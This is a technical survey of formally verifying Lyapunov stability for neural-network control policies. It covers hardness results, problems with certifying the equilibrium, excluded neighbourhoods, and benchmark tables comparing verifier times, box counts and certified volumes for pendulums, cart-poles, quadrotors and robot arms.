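### Could a better method always avoid the growth?

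*On the Difficulty of Deciding Asymptotic Stability of Cubic Homogeneous Vector Fields* (Ahmadi, 2011) proves that deciding whether a system is asymptotically stable is strongly NP-hard when the rate of change of each variable is a sum of cubic terms, such as x₁³ or x₁x₂². A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it, meaning one whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the input, would also give fast methods for a large class of problems, many of which have resisted every attempt to find one. Most researchers believe that no such method exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP). "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even if all the coefficients are short numbers, so the difficulty comes from the number of variables.

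In his thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), Ahmadi explains the idea behind the proof. Trajectories of a cubic system are hard to analyse, so the proof connects a combinatorial problem to the properties of a Lyapunov function instead. A simpler example than Ahmadi's shows how such a connection can work. Take some positive whole numbers a₁, …, aₙ and ask whether they can form two groups with the same sum. Then define a function of n + 1 variables,

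p = (x₁² − y²)² + … + (xₙ² − y²)² + y²(a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ)²,

and let the state always move in the direction in which p falls fastest, at a speed equal to the slope. The equations of motion then contain only cubic terms.

Since p is a sum of squares, it is never negative. Away from the origin, it is zero only if every xᵢ equals either y or −y and the signs make the weighted sum zero. Such signs divide the numbers into two groups with equal sums. If no such division exists, p is positive everywhere except at the origin and falls along every trajectory, so it is a Lyapunov function and the system is stable. If a division exists, the state can rest at a nonzero point where p = 0 and at scaled-down copies of that point arbitrarily close to the origin, so the system is not asymptotically stable.

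The numbers 1, 2 and 3 produce such resting points because they can be split into two groups with equal sums, 1 + 2 = 3. The numbers 1, 2 and 4 can't be split this way, so their system is stable. A fast test for stability would therefore also solve the number puzzle. For n numbers there are 2ⁿ patterns of signs, and each is a direction in which stability might fail. The puzzle is easy when the numbers are small, so this example does not prove the strong NP-hardness in Ahmadi's theorem.

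Restricting the proof to a small neighbourhood does not make the problem easier. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (Ahmadi and Parrilo, 2013) states the theorem for both local and global stability, which are equivalent for these cubic systems because the equations look the same at every scale. Similarly, every shell in the simplified model needs the same number of boxes.

Some methods avoid exponential growth, but they don't always find a proof. Fixing the degree of a sum-of-squares Lyapunov function in advance makes the optimisation problem grow only polynomially with the number of variables. By the formula in Ahmadi's thesis, the problem size for a function of degree 4 is on the order of 364 for 12 variables and 2,600 for 24. But Ahmadi also points out there that, unless P = NP, stable cubic systems cannot always have such functions of low degree. Ahmadi's 2011 paper shows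 that even with two variables, a stable cubic system may need a polynomial Lyapunov function of arbitrarily high degree.

### Checking a given Lyapunov function

These theorems are about deciding whether a system is stable when no Lyapunov function is given. Yarbrough and colleagues showed that the later step of checking a given V is co-NP-complete when V is a ReLU network, which has a constant slope on each of its flat-sided pieces.

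Murty and Kabadi showed in 1987 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given quadratic function G is zero or more anywhere in a given flat-sided region. Yarbrough and colleagues build their proof on this problem. They write G as a sum g₁ + … + g_d and use these functions as the rates of change of the d state variables. They then choose a network V with slope 1 in every variable throughout the region. The rate of change of V is the sum of each slope times the rate of change of the matching variable, which here equals G. So V fails to decrease at exactly the points in the region where G is zero or more. A fast method for checking Lyapunov functions would therefore also answer the question about G.

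The problem assumes that V is positive away from the equilibrium and that the system's only equilibrium is at the origin, but the written proof does not show that the V and the system it constructs have these properties. The conclusion is still plausible, because earlier work had shown that checking general properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

Yarbrough and colleagues also show that part of the difficulty lies in finding the pieces. If the corners of all the pieces are given, checking that V is positive takes only polynomial time, because a linear function on a flat-sided piece reaches its minimum at a corner. But even counting the pieces is hard for a network with one hidden layer. Under assumptions about random networks, the expected number of pieces is of the order of mᵈ/d!, where m is the number of neurons and d is the number of variables. With 24 neurons, this gives 288 pieces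 for two variables and about 265,000 for six. The count grows quickly with the number of variables, though both numbers are far below the 2²⁴, or about 17 million, on/off patterns that 24 neurons can form.

### What hardness means for one particular system

Unlike the box counts, which describe one method, the complexity theorems apply to every method, but only in the worst case. If P ≠ NP, any method that always gives the right answer must take more than polynomial time on some systems. The theorems don't identify these systems, and a particular robot may not be one of them. Engineers can prove that a linear system is stable by solving a matrix equation, even when the system has hundreds of variables.

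In experiments by Yarbrough and colleagues, the number of variables was a poor predictor of difficulty. Their method took about three seconds to check a valid V for a ten-variable epidemic model, but 143 seconds for a four-variable robot arm with a neural controller. The epidemic model tracks the level of infection at ten connected sites. Its equations contain no controller and nothing more complicated than products of two variables. In the related training experiments, V had about a hundred linear pieces for the epidemic model and about three thousand for the arm.

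Alpha-beta-CROWN took 140 seconds on a five-variable version of the epidemic model and 22 seconds on a six-variable version. With seven or more variables, it did not finish within an hour. Each version had its own V, so these times reflect differences between the networks as well as the number of variables.

Engineers choose both the policy and V, so they also have some control over how hard their problem is. Shi and colleagues train the two networks to have tight bounds, which makes them much faster to verify, but warn that verification may still fail if the system has too many dimensions.

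### Why image classifiers with thousands of inputs are different

Alpha-beta-CROWN can also prove properties of image classifiers, which have far more inputs than any of these control systems. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and cutting the range of each number once would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes, a number 925 digits long. The proofs are still possible because they cover a much smaller region and don't require cutting the inputs.

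Verifying an image classifier usually means proving that no small change to one particular image will change its label. Shi and colleagues point out that earlier work on training networks for verification mostly dealt with such small neighbourhoods around individual examples. Suppose each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to two steps up or down. The box is then about 1/64 as wide as the full range in every dimension. On such a small box, the inputs to many ReLUs stay on one side of zero, so those ReLUs add no error, and the others add little. The proof covers only variations of that one image.

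A stability proof has to cover the whole region of interest. If a verifier could settle every box 1/64 as wide as the region in each dimension, a system with eight variables would need 64⁸ boxes, or 2.8 × 10¹⁴. At a million boxes a second, that takes about nine years. Larger boxes would reduce the number, but Shi and colleagues found that bounds computed over the whole region at once are extremely loose.

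When a bound for an image is too loose, the verifier usually splits on whether individual neurons are active or inactive, so the number of subproblems depends on how many neurons are undecided. If 20 ReLUs are undecided, there are at most 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, whether the network has eight inputs or 3,072, and the verifier can often finish without checking them all.

Splitting on activations is less useful for proving stability. Many neurons switch on or off over a large region of states, because the policy has to respond differently in different places. Fixing a neuron also does not directly remove error that arises outside the networks, such as from a sine in the equations of motion or a product in V. In the one-variable example, all the error on the interval from 1 to 3 came from the two squares, so fixing neurons would not have reduced it.

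Splitting the state's box can reduce all these errors together. It narrows the ranges that enter the physics and V, and, as Li and colleagues note, keeps more ReLUs on one side of zero. This suits systems with few variables, but the number of boxes limits its use in higher dimensions. For those, Shi and colleagues suggest also splitting on internal activations during training. This could reduce the error from the networks without splitting every state variable, but the verifier would still have to handle the error from the physics.

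## Why is the equilibrium itself hard to certify?

At the equilibrium, V is zero and the state doesn't move, so the Lyapunov condition becomes 0 ≤ 0. This is true but leaves no margin for error, so cutting a box into smaller ones can't shrink the relaxation error enough to certify the condition there.

In the earlier one-variable example, x⁺ = 0.8x with V = x² and κ = 0.1, the margin is 0.26x². On the box from −h to h, the verifier bounds V(x) from below with a line, which can be no higher than 0 at x = 0. It bounds V(x⁺) from above with another line, which must be at least 0.64h² at x = 0 because V(x⁺) equals 0.64h² at both ends of the box. The lower bound on the margin at x = 0 is therefore −0.64h² at best, even if the policy network adds no error.

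Smaller boxes do not help, because the bound approaches zero at the same rate as the true margin at the edge of the box. Reducing h from 0.1 to 0.01 changes the bound from −0.0064 to −0.000064 and the margin from 0.0026 to 0.000026. Branch-and-bound therefore settles every box some distance from the equilibrium but never stops splitting the boxes that touch it. Interval-based SMT solvers have the same problem because, as *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* explains, the ranges they compute near the equilibrium always contain zero.

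The problem is worse if the policy is slightly wrong at the equilibrium. Suppose the network in the example computes u = −x + 0.01. The system then comes to rest at 0.01 instead of 0, and the margin at 0 is −0.000004, so the condition is false and no verifier should accept it. A penalty during training shrinks this offset but doesn't eliminate it. Yang and colleagues remove it by subtracting the network's output at the equilibrium from its output everywhere and adding the correct action. They also build V to be zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere for any parameters, so the verifier doesn't have to check positivity. That check would be hard near the equilibrium for the same reason, since V also vanishes there.

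### Cutting at the equilibrium

Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule of alpha-beta-CROWN to favour cuts through the equilibrium, since the bounds have to be tightest there. In the example, this splits the box from −h to h into two boxes, each with the equilibrium at one end. On the box from 0 to h, the best choice of lines improves the bound from −0.64h² to about −0.11h². The bound is still negative because a line below x² that is exact at 0 has to be flat, while the line above V(x⁺) has to rise.

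The cut is enough if V has a sharp point at the equilibrium. With V = |x|, the margin is 0.1|x|. On the box from 0 to h, V(x) and V(x⁺) are both linear, so the verifier computes the margin exactly as 0.1x. This is never negative, so the proof includes the equilibrium.

One of the two forms of V that Yang and colleagues use is built from absolute values like this, but with several state variables, its creases usually run through the equilibrium at an angle to the axes. If V contains a term such as |x₁ − x₂|, the crease x₁ = x₂ is a diagonal of every square that has one corner at the equilibrium and extends in both positive directions. Cuts parallel to the axes can't remove the crease from all the boxes that touch the equilibrium, so some relaxation error remains.

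### Leaving out a small neighbourhood

Many methods leave out a small region around the equilibrium and check the condition everywhere else. On its own, this proves that trajectories reach the region, but they may not converge to the equilibrium. For example, in the system ẋ = 0.0001x − x³, the function V = x² decreases whenever |x| is greater than 0.01, so a check that leaves out everything within 0.02 of the equilibrium at 0 succeeds. But that equilibrium is unstable, and every trajectory that starts elsewhere converges to 0.01 or −0.01.

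In continuous time, the check also shows that trajectories that reach the hole never leave the smallest sublevel set of V containing it, provided this set lies inside the checked region. The set can be much larger than the hole. If V = x² + 100y² and the hole has radius 0.01, the set extends 0.1 from the equilibrium along the x-axis.

Yarbrough and colleagues compare the size of the hole in their own verifier, Hyperlyve, with those in other tools:

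| Tool | Approximate exclusion radius | How it checks V |
|---|---|---|
| LyZNet | 10⁻² | dReal, with a quadratic and a neural V |
| FOSSIL | 10⁻⁴ | dReal, with a polynomial V |
| Hyperlyve | 10⁻⁶ | bounds on each linear piece of a ReLU network V |

They also give a radius of about 0.1 for the method that Li and colleagues published in 2025, but that figure is rescaled, so it is hard to compare with the others. According to Yarbrough and colleagues, FOSSIL has to exclude a region around the equilibrium because of dReal's numerical tolerance. A larger excluded region is not necessarily a weaker result, because a separate proof near the equilibrium can cover it. Such proofs usually use a quadratic function like the one in LyZNet.

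Hyperlyve can use a smaller hole because its V has a constant slope on each piece, so only the physics and the policy need relaxing. This leaves less error when the numbers are small. The margin also shrinks more slowly near the equilibrium. At a distance of 10⁻⁶ from it, the quadratic V in the one-variable example has a margin of 2.6 × 10⁻¹³, while V = |x| has a margin of 10⁻⁷. Rounding matters at this scale, since single-precision arithmetic has errors of around 10⁻⁷ on numbers close to 1.

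Under the theorem behind Hyperlyve, the system is asymptotically stable if V decreases at every state except the equilibrium. The program doesn't check the other states inside the 10⁻⁶ hole, and Yarbrough and colleagues give no separate proof for them. Changing the coefficient in the example above from 0.0001 to 10⁻¹⁴ would put the two resting points at a distance of 10⁻⁷, inside the hole. The computation therefore proves convergence to a tiny region rather than to a point, though an error that small would hardly matter for a real machine.

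### Allowing a small tolerance

A verifier can also cover the whole box and check a slightly weaker condition. The example code in Li and colleagues' tutorial sets κ to 0.1 and requires V(x⁺) to be less than 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. With this condition, the verifier can finish in the one-variable example because the box from −h to h passes once h is below about 0.00125.

If the state stays in the checked region, repeating this inequality shows that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁵, the tolerance divided by κ, but not what happens below that level. If V = x², that level is about 0.003 from the equilibrium, so a tolerance of one millionth has much the same effect as a hole three thousand times as wide as Hyperlyve's.

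The term with κ is essential. The tutorial first introduces the condition without this term, requiring only that V(x⁺) − V(x) be less than the tolerance. A system that never moves would satisfy this simplified condition at every state.

### A local proof from the linearisation

A separate argument can prove convergence inside the small region around the equilibrium that the solver excludes. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* uses dReal to check a neural Lyapunov function V outside this region and a calculation based on the linearisation to prove convergence inside it. The method first scales the state variables so that each runs from −1 to 1 over the region of interest. In the example that holds an iron ball below a magnet, the excluded region has a radius of σ = 0.04 in these units, or 0.06 mm in the ball's height.

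The local calculation splits the closed-loop dynamics ż = Az + g(z) into a linear part Az and a remainder g(z), where z is the scaled state and A contains the first derivatives at the equilibrium. If every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, the linear part is stable, and some quadratic function zᵀPz decreases along its trajectories. Otherwise the method rejects the policy and goes back to training.

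For the linear part alone, zᵀPz decreases at a rate of at least q|z|², where q is the smallest eigenvalue of −(AᵀP + PA). The remainder g may work against this decrease, but Taylor's theorem limits its size. If the matrix of second derivatives of the i-th equation has norm at most Hᵢ, the i-th component of g is at most ½Hᵢ|z|². Together these give

rate of change of zᵀPz ≤ −(q − K|z|)|z|²,

where K is the sum of each Hᵢ times the length of the i-th row of P. The right-hand side is negative whenever z is not zero and |z| is less than q/K.

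This works right up to the equilibrium because |z|² multiplies the whole expression. The sign depends only on q − K|z|, which is close to q, and therefore positive, for small z. Box-based bounds don't factor out |z|², so they have to compare two quantities that both shrink to zero.

Tedrake's system ẋ = −x + x³ is simple enough to work through by hand. A is −1, and with P = 1, q is 2. The second derivative is 6x, which is at most 3 in magnitude when |x| ≤ 0.5, so K = 3 and q/K is about 0.67. Since this is more than 0.5, x² decreases at every state within 0.5 of the equilibrium except the equilibrium itself. A verifier would only have to check the states further out.

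The argument uses second derivatives, so the policy must be smooth near the equilibrium. The paper uses tanh networks, which are smooth everywhere. A ReLU network may not be differentiable at the equilibrium, in which case the closed loop may have no single linearisation there.

### Joining the inner and outer proofs

dReal's check shows that V falls at no less than some fixed rate outside the ball. A trajectory that starts in a sublevel set of V inside the cube must therefore enter the ball in finite time. But it could leave again, because the ball is generally not a sublevel set of either V or zᵀPz. V may rise while the trajectory is inside, so the two checks alone don't rule out a trajectory that enters and leaves the ball forever.

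To rule this out, the local proof must cover a set that contains the whole ball and that trajectories cannot leave. The sublevel sets of zᵀPz are ellipsoids, and trajectories cannot leave one on which zᵀPz decreases. Suppose P has eigenvalues 1 and 0.25 and the ball has radius 0.1. The smallest ellipse around the ball then extends 0.2 from the equilibrium in its long direction, so the local proof must reach at least that far. In general, the requirement is

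σ < (q/K) √(λ_min/λ_max),

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P. The method chooses P by convex optimisation, with an objective that favours a large q and a nearly round ellipsoid, since both raise this threshold.

Once a trajectory enters the ball, it is inside the ellipsoid and stays in the ellipsoid, where zᵀPz decreases to zero. If the same V decreased both inside and outside the ball, it would decrease along the whole trajectory, so the two regions would only have to meet, not overlap.

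The choice of σ is a compromise. A larger ball requires the local proof to hold farther from the equilibrium, while a smaller one requires dReal to check states where the margin is tiny. The paper reports that the check is most likely to fail near the surface of the ball, so 30 per cent of the attempts to find violations during training start there.

All three of the paper's examples meet the requirement:

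| System | Radius σ | Threshold | Threshold divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system (a chaotic three-variable model) | 0.1 | 0.8277 | 8.3 |
| Magnetic levitation | 0.04 | 0.0617 | 1.5 |
| Inverted pendulum, noisy data | 0.05 | 0.2118 | 4.2 |

The pendulum result is meant to hold for every model consistent with the noisy measurements. Its threshold falls as the number of measurements grows, because the assumed limit on total noise also grows.

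### Is the bound on the second derivatives a proof?

The soundness of the inner certificate depends on the numbers Hᵢ, which the paper estimates but does not prove. It samples many states from the ball, computes the second derivatives at each one and takes the largest value, but the true maximum may lie between the samples. The dReal check closes this gap only outside the ball.

The last column of the table shows how much this could matter. The threshold is inversely proportional to the second derivatives, so for the Lorenz system the samples would have to underestimate their true maximum by a factor of more than eight for the requirement to fail. That is unlikely with dense sampling in such a small ball. For magnetic levitation, a factor of just over 1.5 would be enough.

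A proven bound would be easy to compute for the Lorenz policy, which has a single hidden layer of 80 tanh neurons. The second derivative of tanh never exceeds 0.77 in absolute value, so each neuron contributes at most 0.77 times the absolute value of its output weight times the squared length of its input weight vector. The physics adds only constants. This bound would be looser than the sampled value, but the margin in the Lorenz example is large enough to allow for that.

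The paper also bounds the second derivatives only over the ball of radius σ, but then uses that bound out to the distance q/K, which may be much larger. For Tedrake's system with σ = 0.1, the largest second derivative in the ball is 0.6, so the formula implies that x² decreases out to 3.3, when it actually increases beyond 1. The error is harmless with one variable, because the smallest ellipsoid around the ball is the ball itself. With more variables, the ellipsoid usually extends beyond the ball, into states where the second derivatives may be larger. Bounding them over a ball of radius σ√(λ_max/λ_min), which contains the smallest suitable ellipsoid, would fix this. Without these two repairs, the paper proves for its models that trajectories reach the small ball, but gives only strong numerical evidence that they converge to the equilibrium.

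## How large are the systems that have been fully verified?

A system is fully verified when a sound program has checked the Lyapunov condition over a whole region, for a neural policy and the system's own equations of motion. The largest systems that pass this check in recent benchmarks have eight state variables. One is a planar quadrotor with lidar, which Shi and colleagues verified in less than an hour. The other is a SCARA arm, a type of factory robot. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* verifies it with its own verifier, listed in the table as the Lipschitz verifier.

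| System | State variables | Verifier | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | alpha-beta-CROWN, Shi and colleagues | 2.2 s (12 s from scratch) | Verified |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | alpha-beta-CROWN, Li and colleagues | 3.9 s | Verified outside a small region |
| Pendulum | 2 | Lipschitz verifier | 0.7 s | Verified outside a small ball |
| Cart-pole | 4 | alpha-beta-CROWN, Shi and colleagues | 2.7 s (68 s from scratch) | Verified |
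| Cart-pole | 4 | Lipschitz verifier | 13 s | Verified outside a small ball |
| Cart-pole | 4 | alpha-beta-CROWN, Li and colleagues | 21 hours | Verified outside a small region |
| Two-link arm | 4 | Hyperlyve | 143 s (53 min with training of V) | Verified outside a tiny box |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | alpha-beta-CROWN, Shi and colleagues | 16 s (109 s from scratch) | Verified |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | alpha-beta-CROWN, Yang and colleagues | 1.1 hours | Verified |
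| Planar quadrotor | 6 | alpha-beta-CROWN, Shi and colleagues | 49 s (144 s from scratch) | Verified |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Lipschitz verifier | 8.4 min | Verified outside a small ball |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | alpha-beta-CROWN, Li and colleagues | 58 hours | Only invariance verified |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | alpha-beta-CROWN, Yang and colleagues | 8.9 hours | Verified |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | alpha-beta-CROWN, Shi and colleagues | 0.8 hours (over 12 hours from scratch) | Verified, but unfinished from scratch |
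| SCARA arm | 8 | Lipschitz verifier | 9.5 hours | Verified outside a small ball |
| Epidemic model, no controller | 10 | Hyperlyve | 3.3 s (77 s with training of V) | Verified outside a tiny box |

"From scratch" means that the verifier starts with the whole region as one box. The shorter times of Shi and colleagues come from runs that start with the boxes their training already cut. For the Lipschitz verifier, the table gives the time for the decrease condition, which takes almost the whole run on the larger systems. The plain "verified" entries may also have a gap at the equilibrium, where, according to Li and colleagues, the method of Yang and colleagues leaves out a small rectangle.

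### The two systems with eight variables

The quadrotor with lidar has only four physical variables: height, tilt and their rates of change. The model leaves out horizontal motion, which cannot be inferred from distances to flat ground. The other four variables are the errors in the estimates that the policy relies on. Mechanically, this problem is simpler than the six-variable quadrotor's, where the policy must also hold a horizontal position but receives the exact state.

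It was still by far the hardest system that Shi and colleagues verified. Alpha-beta-CROWN checked 2.75 billion boxes, compared with 154 million for the six-variable quadrotor. The region was also much narrower, extending 0.1 metres from the target height instead of 0.75, and 0.2 metres per second in vertical speed instead of 4.

Training did part of the verification work before the 0.8 hours began. It took two hours and ended with 20 million boxes, 94 per cent of which already passed. The verifier loaded these boxes and split only the ones that failed. Yang and colleagues' earlier certificate for this quadrotor took 8.9 hours to verify and covers less than a hundredth of the volume. Their training took only seven and a half minutes, so the total time including training was 2.8 hours for the newer method and 9 hours for the older one. For the six-variable quadrotor, the newer method cut verification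 from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds but took longer overall, 1.5 hours against 1.2.

The SCARA arm has eight variables, none of which are estimation errors, because its policy receives the exact state. On a desktop computer with one graphics card, the verifier took 9 seconds to show that V is positive, 8 seconds to show that a sublevel set of V contains the small excluded ball, and 9.5 hours to show that V decreases. On the processor alone, the last check did not finish within 12 hours. The proof allows for outside disturbances up to a given size, so it shows that the arm ends up near its target and stays there, but not that it comes to rest exactly at the target.

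With the same verifier, the decrease check took 13 seconds for the cart-pole, 8.4 minutes for the planar quadrotor and 9.5 hours for the SCARA arm. Each step added two variables and multiplied the time, first by 38 and then by 68. If every further pair of variables also multiplied it by 68, the check would take roughly four weeks for a system with ten variables and five years for one with twelve.

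The simplified shell model in the section on state dimension gives a similar factor, about 64 per pair of variables, if the bounds are fairly loose (C = 4c). The match is partly luck, since these are three different machines with separately trained networks. But the times are no evidence that real systems avoid the exponential growth.

### Claims about more than eight variables

The ten-variable system in the table is the epidemic model, which has no controller. Yarbrough and colleagues tested versions of it with three to ten connected sites. Of their systems, only the pendulum and the two-link arm have neural policies. The epidemic result shows that Hyperlyve can check a neural V in ten dimensions, but it is weak evidence of how hard a ten-variable robot would be to verify.

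The model is also easier to verify than its size suggests. Infection levels cannot be negative, so the equilibrium, where nobody is infected, lies at a corner of the region instead of in the middle. The proof therefore has to cover only one of the 1,024 (2¹⁰) equal cubes that would make up a ten-dimensional cube centred on the equilibrium.

Training and checking V took 30 seconds for eight sites, 17 for nine and 77 for ten, so adding a site did not always increase the time. The final check took just over three seconds for every size, so almost all the variation came from the search for a valid V. Another tool, FOSSIL, was faster than Hyperlyve for three and four sites, but it took almost two minutes for five and eleven minutes for seven, and it reached the one-hour limit with eight.

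Two papers reach twelve variables with a quadrotor that moves in three dimensions, but neither fully proves stability for the original equations. Dai and colleagues prove it only for a neural network that approximates the quadrotor.

In 2025, Li and colleagues trained a policy for a quadrotor with twelve state variables. They simulated more than a million trajectories from their estimated region of attraction, and all of them converged. However, longer searches often still found states where the Lyapunov function V did not decrease, even after extended training to eliminate such states. These states rule out a stability proof using that V, though the policy may still be stable.

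The same paper has no full proof for its six-variable systems either. For a planar aircraft, a planar quadrotor and a ducted fan, a search for violations found none, which is not a proof. The only formal result is for the quadrotor, where the verifier took 58 hours to show that V decreases wherever it lies between 0.2 and 0.20001. A trajectory that starts with V below 0.2 therefore cannot cross this band and stays in that sublevel set. It may not converge to the equilibrium, because the check does not cover lower values of V.

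### What the box counts show

Shi and colleagues report how many boxes the verifier visited for each system, from 12 for a pendulum with a strong motor to 2.75 billion for the quadrotor with lidar. The cart-pole, which has four variables, needed 17,940 boxes, fewer than a path-following vehicle with two variables, which needed 60,079 or 78,144 depending on its steering limit.

But these numbers apparently leave out the boxes the verifier loaded from training. For the pendulum with the strong motor, it loaded 68,686 boxes, so a full count could not be as low as 12. The cart-pole started with 3.8 million boxes and the path-following vehicle with 0.6 or 1.3 million, so the cart-pole needed more boxes in total. The cart-pole also took longer to verify from scratch, 68 seconds compared with 17 to 19.

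The counts are more useful in combination with the share of boxes that training left undecided. Dividing the boxes visited by the boxes left undecided gives the average amount of further cutting that a difficult box required:

| System | State variables | Boxes after training | Left undecided | Visited by the verifier | Visited per undecided box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 2.3 million | 2,100 | 14,196 | 7 |
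| Path-following vehicle, tight steering limit | 2 | 1.3 million | 5,300 | 78,144 | 15 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 3.8 million | 1,900 | 17,940 | 9 |
| Pendulum with angle sensor | 4 | 3.4 million | 10,000 | 134,187 | 13 |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 19 million | 835,000 | 41 million | 49 |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | 29 million | 1.3 million | 154 million | 120 |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | 20 million | 1.2 million | 2.75 billion | 2,200 |

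The last column shows no clear difference between two and four variables, but it rises steeply at six and eight. Verification of both quadrotors started with a little over a million undecided boxes, but each box took about eighteen times as much work for the quadrotor with eight variables.

Halving every side of a six-dimensional box once produces 64 small boxes, or 127 in total with the original and the intermediate ones. This is close to the average for the six-variable quadrotor. In eight dimensions, the same cuts involve 511 boxes, and the quadrotor with lidar needed more than four times that number. Its difficult boxes therefore had more sides to cut and, on average, needed more than one cut per side.

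### Why systems of the same size differ

Verification time can vary greatly even when the number of variables stays the same. For the cart-pole, alpha-beta-CROWN took 68 seconds from scratch to verify the networks of Shi and colleagues and 21 hours to verify those of Li and colleagues, over a thousand times as long, although both papers use the same masses, pole length and force limit. Moving from the cart-pole to the six-variable quadrotor only about doubled the time for Shi and colleagues, from 68 to 144 seconds.

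Several differences between the two papers could explain this. Li and colleagues certified a region hundreds of times larger than the one they obtained with an earlier version of Shi and colleagues' method. Li and colleagues also used a neural network for V, while Shi and colleagues used a quadratic function for the cart-pole. Finally, Li and colleagues worked in continuous time, where the condition is harder to bound. Nobody has measured these effects separately, so it is unclear which matters most.

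The size of the region alone can make a large difference to how long a tool takes. Yarbrough and colleagues tested the two-variable system that has no polynomial Lyapunov function on two regions, one ten times as wide as the other in one direction. On the wider region, Hyperlyve's time rose from 8 to 19 seconds, FOSSIL's from 12 seconds to more than an hour, and that of Li and colleagues' method from about seven minutes to more than an hour. But LyZNet, which chooses its own region of attraction within the domain, became slightly faster.

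The motor's torque limit also affects how hard a system is to verify. Shi and colleagues trained pendulum policies over the same region of interest for two motors, one with a maximum torque about eight times what gravity exerts on a horizontal pendulum and one with a maximum only 2 per cent above it. With the strong motor, training ended with about 69,000 boxes and the verifier visited 12 more. With the weak one, training ended with 2.3 million boxes and the verifier visited 14,196 more. The weak motor probably needs more boxes because it often has to work at its limit, which leaves V less room to decrease. The verification times hardly differ, at 1.8 and 2.2 seconds, because both runs are short.

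The equations of motion partly explain why the two-link arm was so hard for its size. The policy has to hold the arm straight out against gravity. A torque at one joint accelerates both links by amounts that depend on the elbow angle, and the equations also include the forces the moving links exert on each other. The region extends only 22.5 degrees either way for each joint.

Even so, Hyperlyve needed 53 minutes to find and verify a V for the arm, compared with 11 seconds for its pendulum. The arm's mechanics are not the only cause of the longer time, because its policy is also much larger, with four layers of 64 neurons instead of two layers of six. The final check took only 143 seconds of the 53 minutes, but alpha-beta-CROWN and another verifier, Vibecheck, both failed to check the same V within an hour.

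It can also take a long time to reject a V that is almost right. Late in the arm's training, one candidate decreased nearly everywhere. Alpha-beta-CROWN took 53 minutes to find a state where the candidate failed, Hyperlyve took 13 seconds, and Vibecheck found none within an hour. All three tools took less than three seconds to find a violation in an early candidate with hundreds of faulty pieces. Training methods that wait for the verifier to find a mistake can therefore slow down just as they approach a valid proof.

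The choice of networks also affects how long the computation takes. In the Lipschitz experiments, adding layers to V raised the time for the cart-pole from 13 seconds with two layers to 29 with three and 78 with four. For the SCARA arm, halving the limit on the slope of V cut the time from 9.5 hours to 5.1. Only V changed in these comparisons, while the mechanics and the number of variables stayed the same.

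### Can the times be compared?

The times in the table cannot be used to rank the methods, because the verifiers ran on different computers and proved different statements about different networks and regions. Hyperlyve ran on a 64-core processor without a graphics card, while Yarbrough and colleagues ran the tools based on alpha-beta-CROWN on a data-centre graphics card. The Lipschitz verifier ran on a desktop computer.

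Many of the comparisons also come from the developers of one of the competing methods, who ran the other tools themselves. The results may still be correct, but it is hard to set up someone else's software as well as its developers would. Li and colleagues report verification times of three to four seconds for their two-variable systems. When Yarbrough and colleagues ran the same method on two-variable systems of their own, verification took 150 to 200 seconds, after several minutes of preparation. The systems and hardware differed, so the gap is not evidence of a mistake, but it shows that verification times in one paper are a poor guide to those in another.

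The Lipschitz paper's comparison with alpha-beta-CROWN on the decrease condition has a similar problem. It produced a valid time only for the pendulum, 4.4 seconds against 0.7. On four other systems, including the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor, alpha-beta-CROWN returned invalid numbers, and on the SCARA arm it stopped with an internal error. Other teams have verified cart-poles and planar quadrotors with the same program by using a different form of the condition, so these failures show that the program could not process this formulation, not that the systems are too large for it.

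Verification times also exclude attempts that never produced a certificate. Li and colleagues trained each method five times from different random starting points. On their two-variable systems, Yang and colleagues' method succeeded in three to five of the five attempts, and Shi and colleagues' method in two to five. On the cart-pole, Shi and colleagues' method succeeded only once. Li and colleagues' own method succeeded every time on these systems. Shi and colleagues published the current version of their work in June 2026, after this comparison, so the success rates may no longer apply.

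### How large are the policies?

Size also depends on the network, and many of the verified policies are very small networks. Shi and colleagues use eight neurons in each hidden layer, and their policies for the cart-pole, the planar aircraft and the quadrotors have only one hidden layer. The quadrotor with lidar has another eight neurons in the network that corrects its estimates. For these systems V is a quadratic function, which keeps the calculation small.

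The two-link arm's policy, with 256 neurons, is much larger than these, but its system has only four variables. Yarbrough and colleagues also ran Hyperlyve on an eight-input policy from an aerospace benchmark, with two layers of 256 neurons. In 16 minutes, the program listed all 6.4 million pieces on which that network is linear. Neither competing program finished within an hour. The run involved no equations of motion and no Lyapunov function, so it does not prove stability. To certify such a policy, Hyperlyve would still need a valid V and would have to bound the policy and the physics together on every piece of V.

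## How much of a policy's behaviour does a certificate cover?

The policies in the previous section return an action for every state the machine could be in, but the proofs cover only the set S, the states in the chosen box where V is below the threshold ρ. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* calls such a set a certified inner approximation of the region of attraction. A certificate applies only to the network weights and system equations used in the proof. If an engineer retrains the policy or fits a heavier battery, the closed loop changes and needs a new proof.

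### The certified share of the box

Shi and colleagues report the sides of each box and the volume of each core. Dividing the second volume by the first gives the share of the box that the proof covers. For the cart-pole, all four variables run from −1 to 1, so the box has volume 2⁴ = 16. The core has volume 1.35, which is about 8 per cent. The shares and widths in this table are arithmetic from the published figures, not results that the paper reports:

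| System | State variables | Volume of the box | Certified volume | Certified share | Equivalent width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 576 | 505.4 | 88% | 94% |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 576 | 457.9 | 79% | 89% |
| Path-following vehicle, loose steering limit | 2 | 36 | 20.79 | 58% | 76% |
| Path-following vehicle, tight steering limit | 2 | 36 | 14.03 | 39% | 62% |
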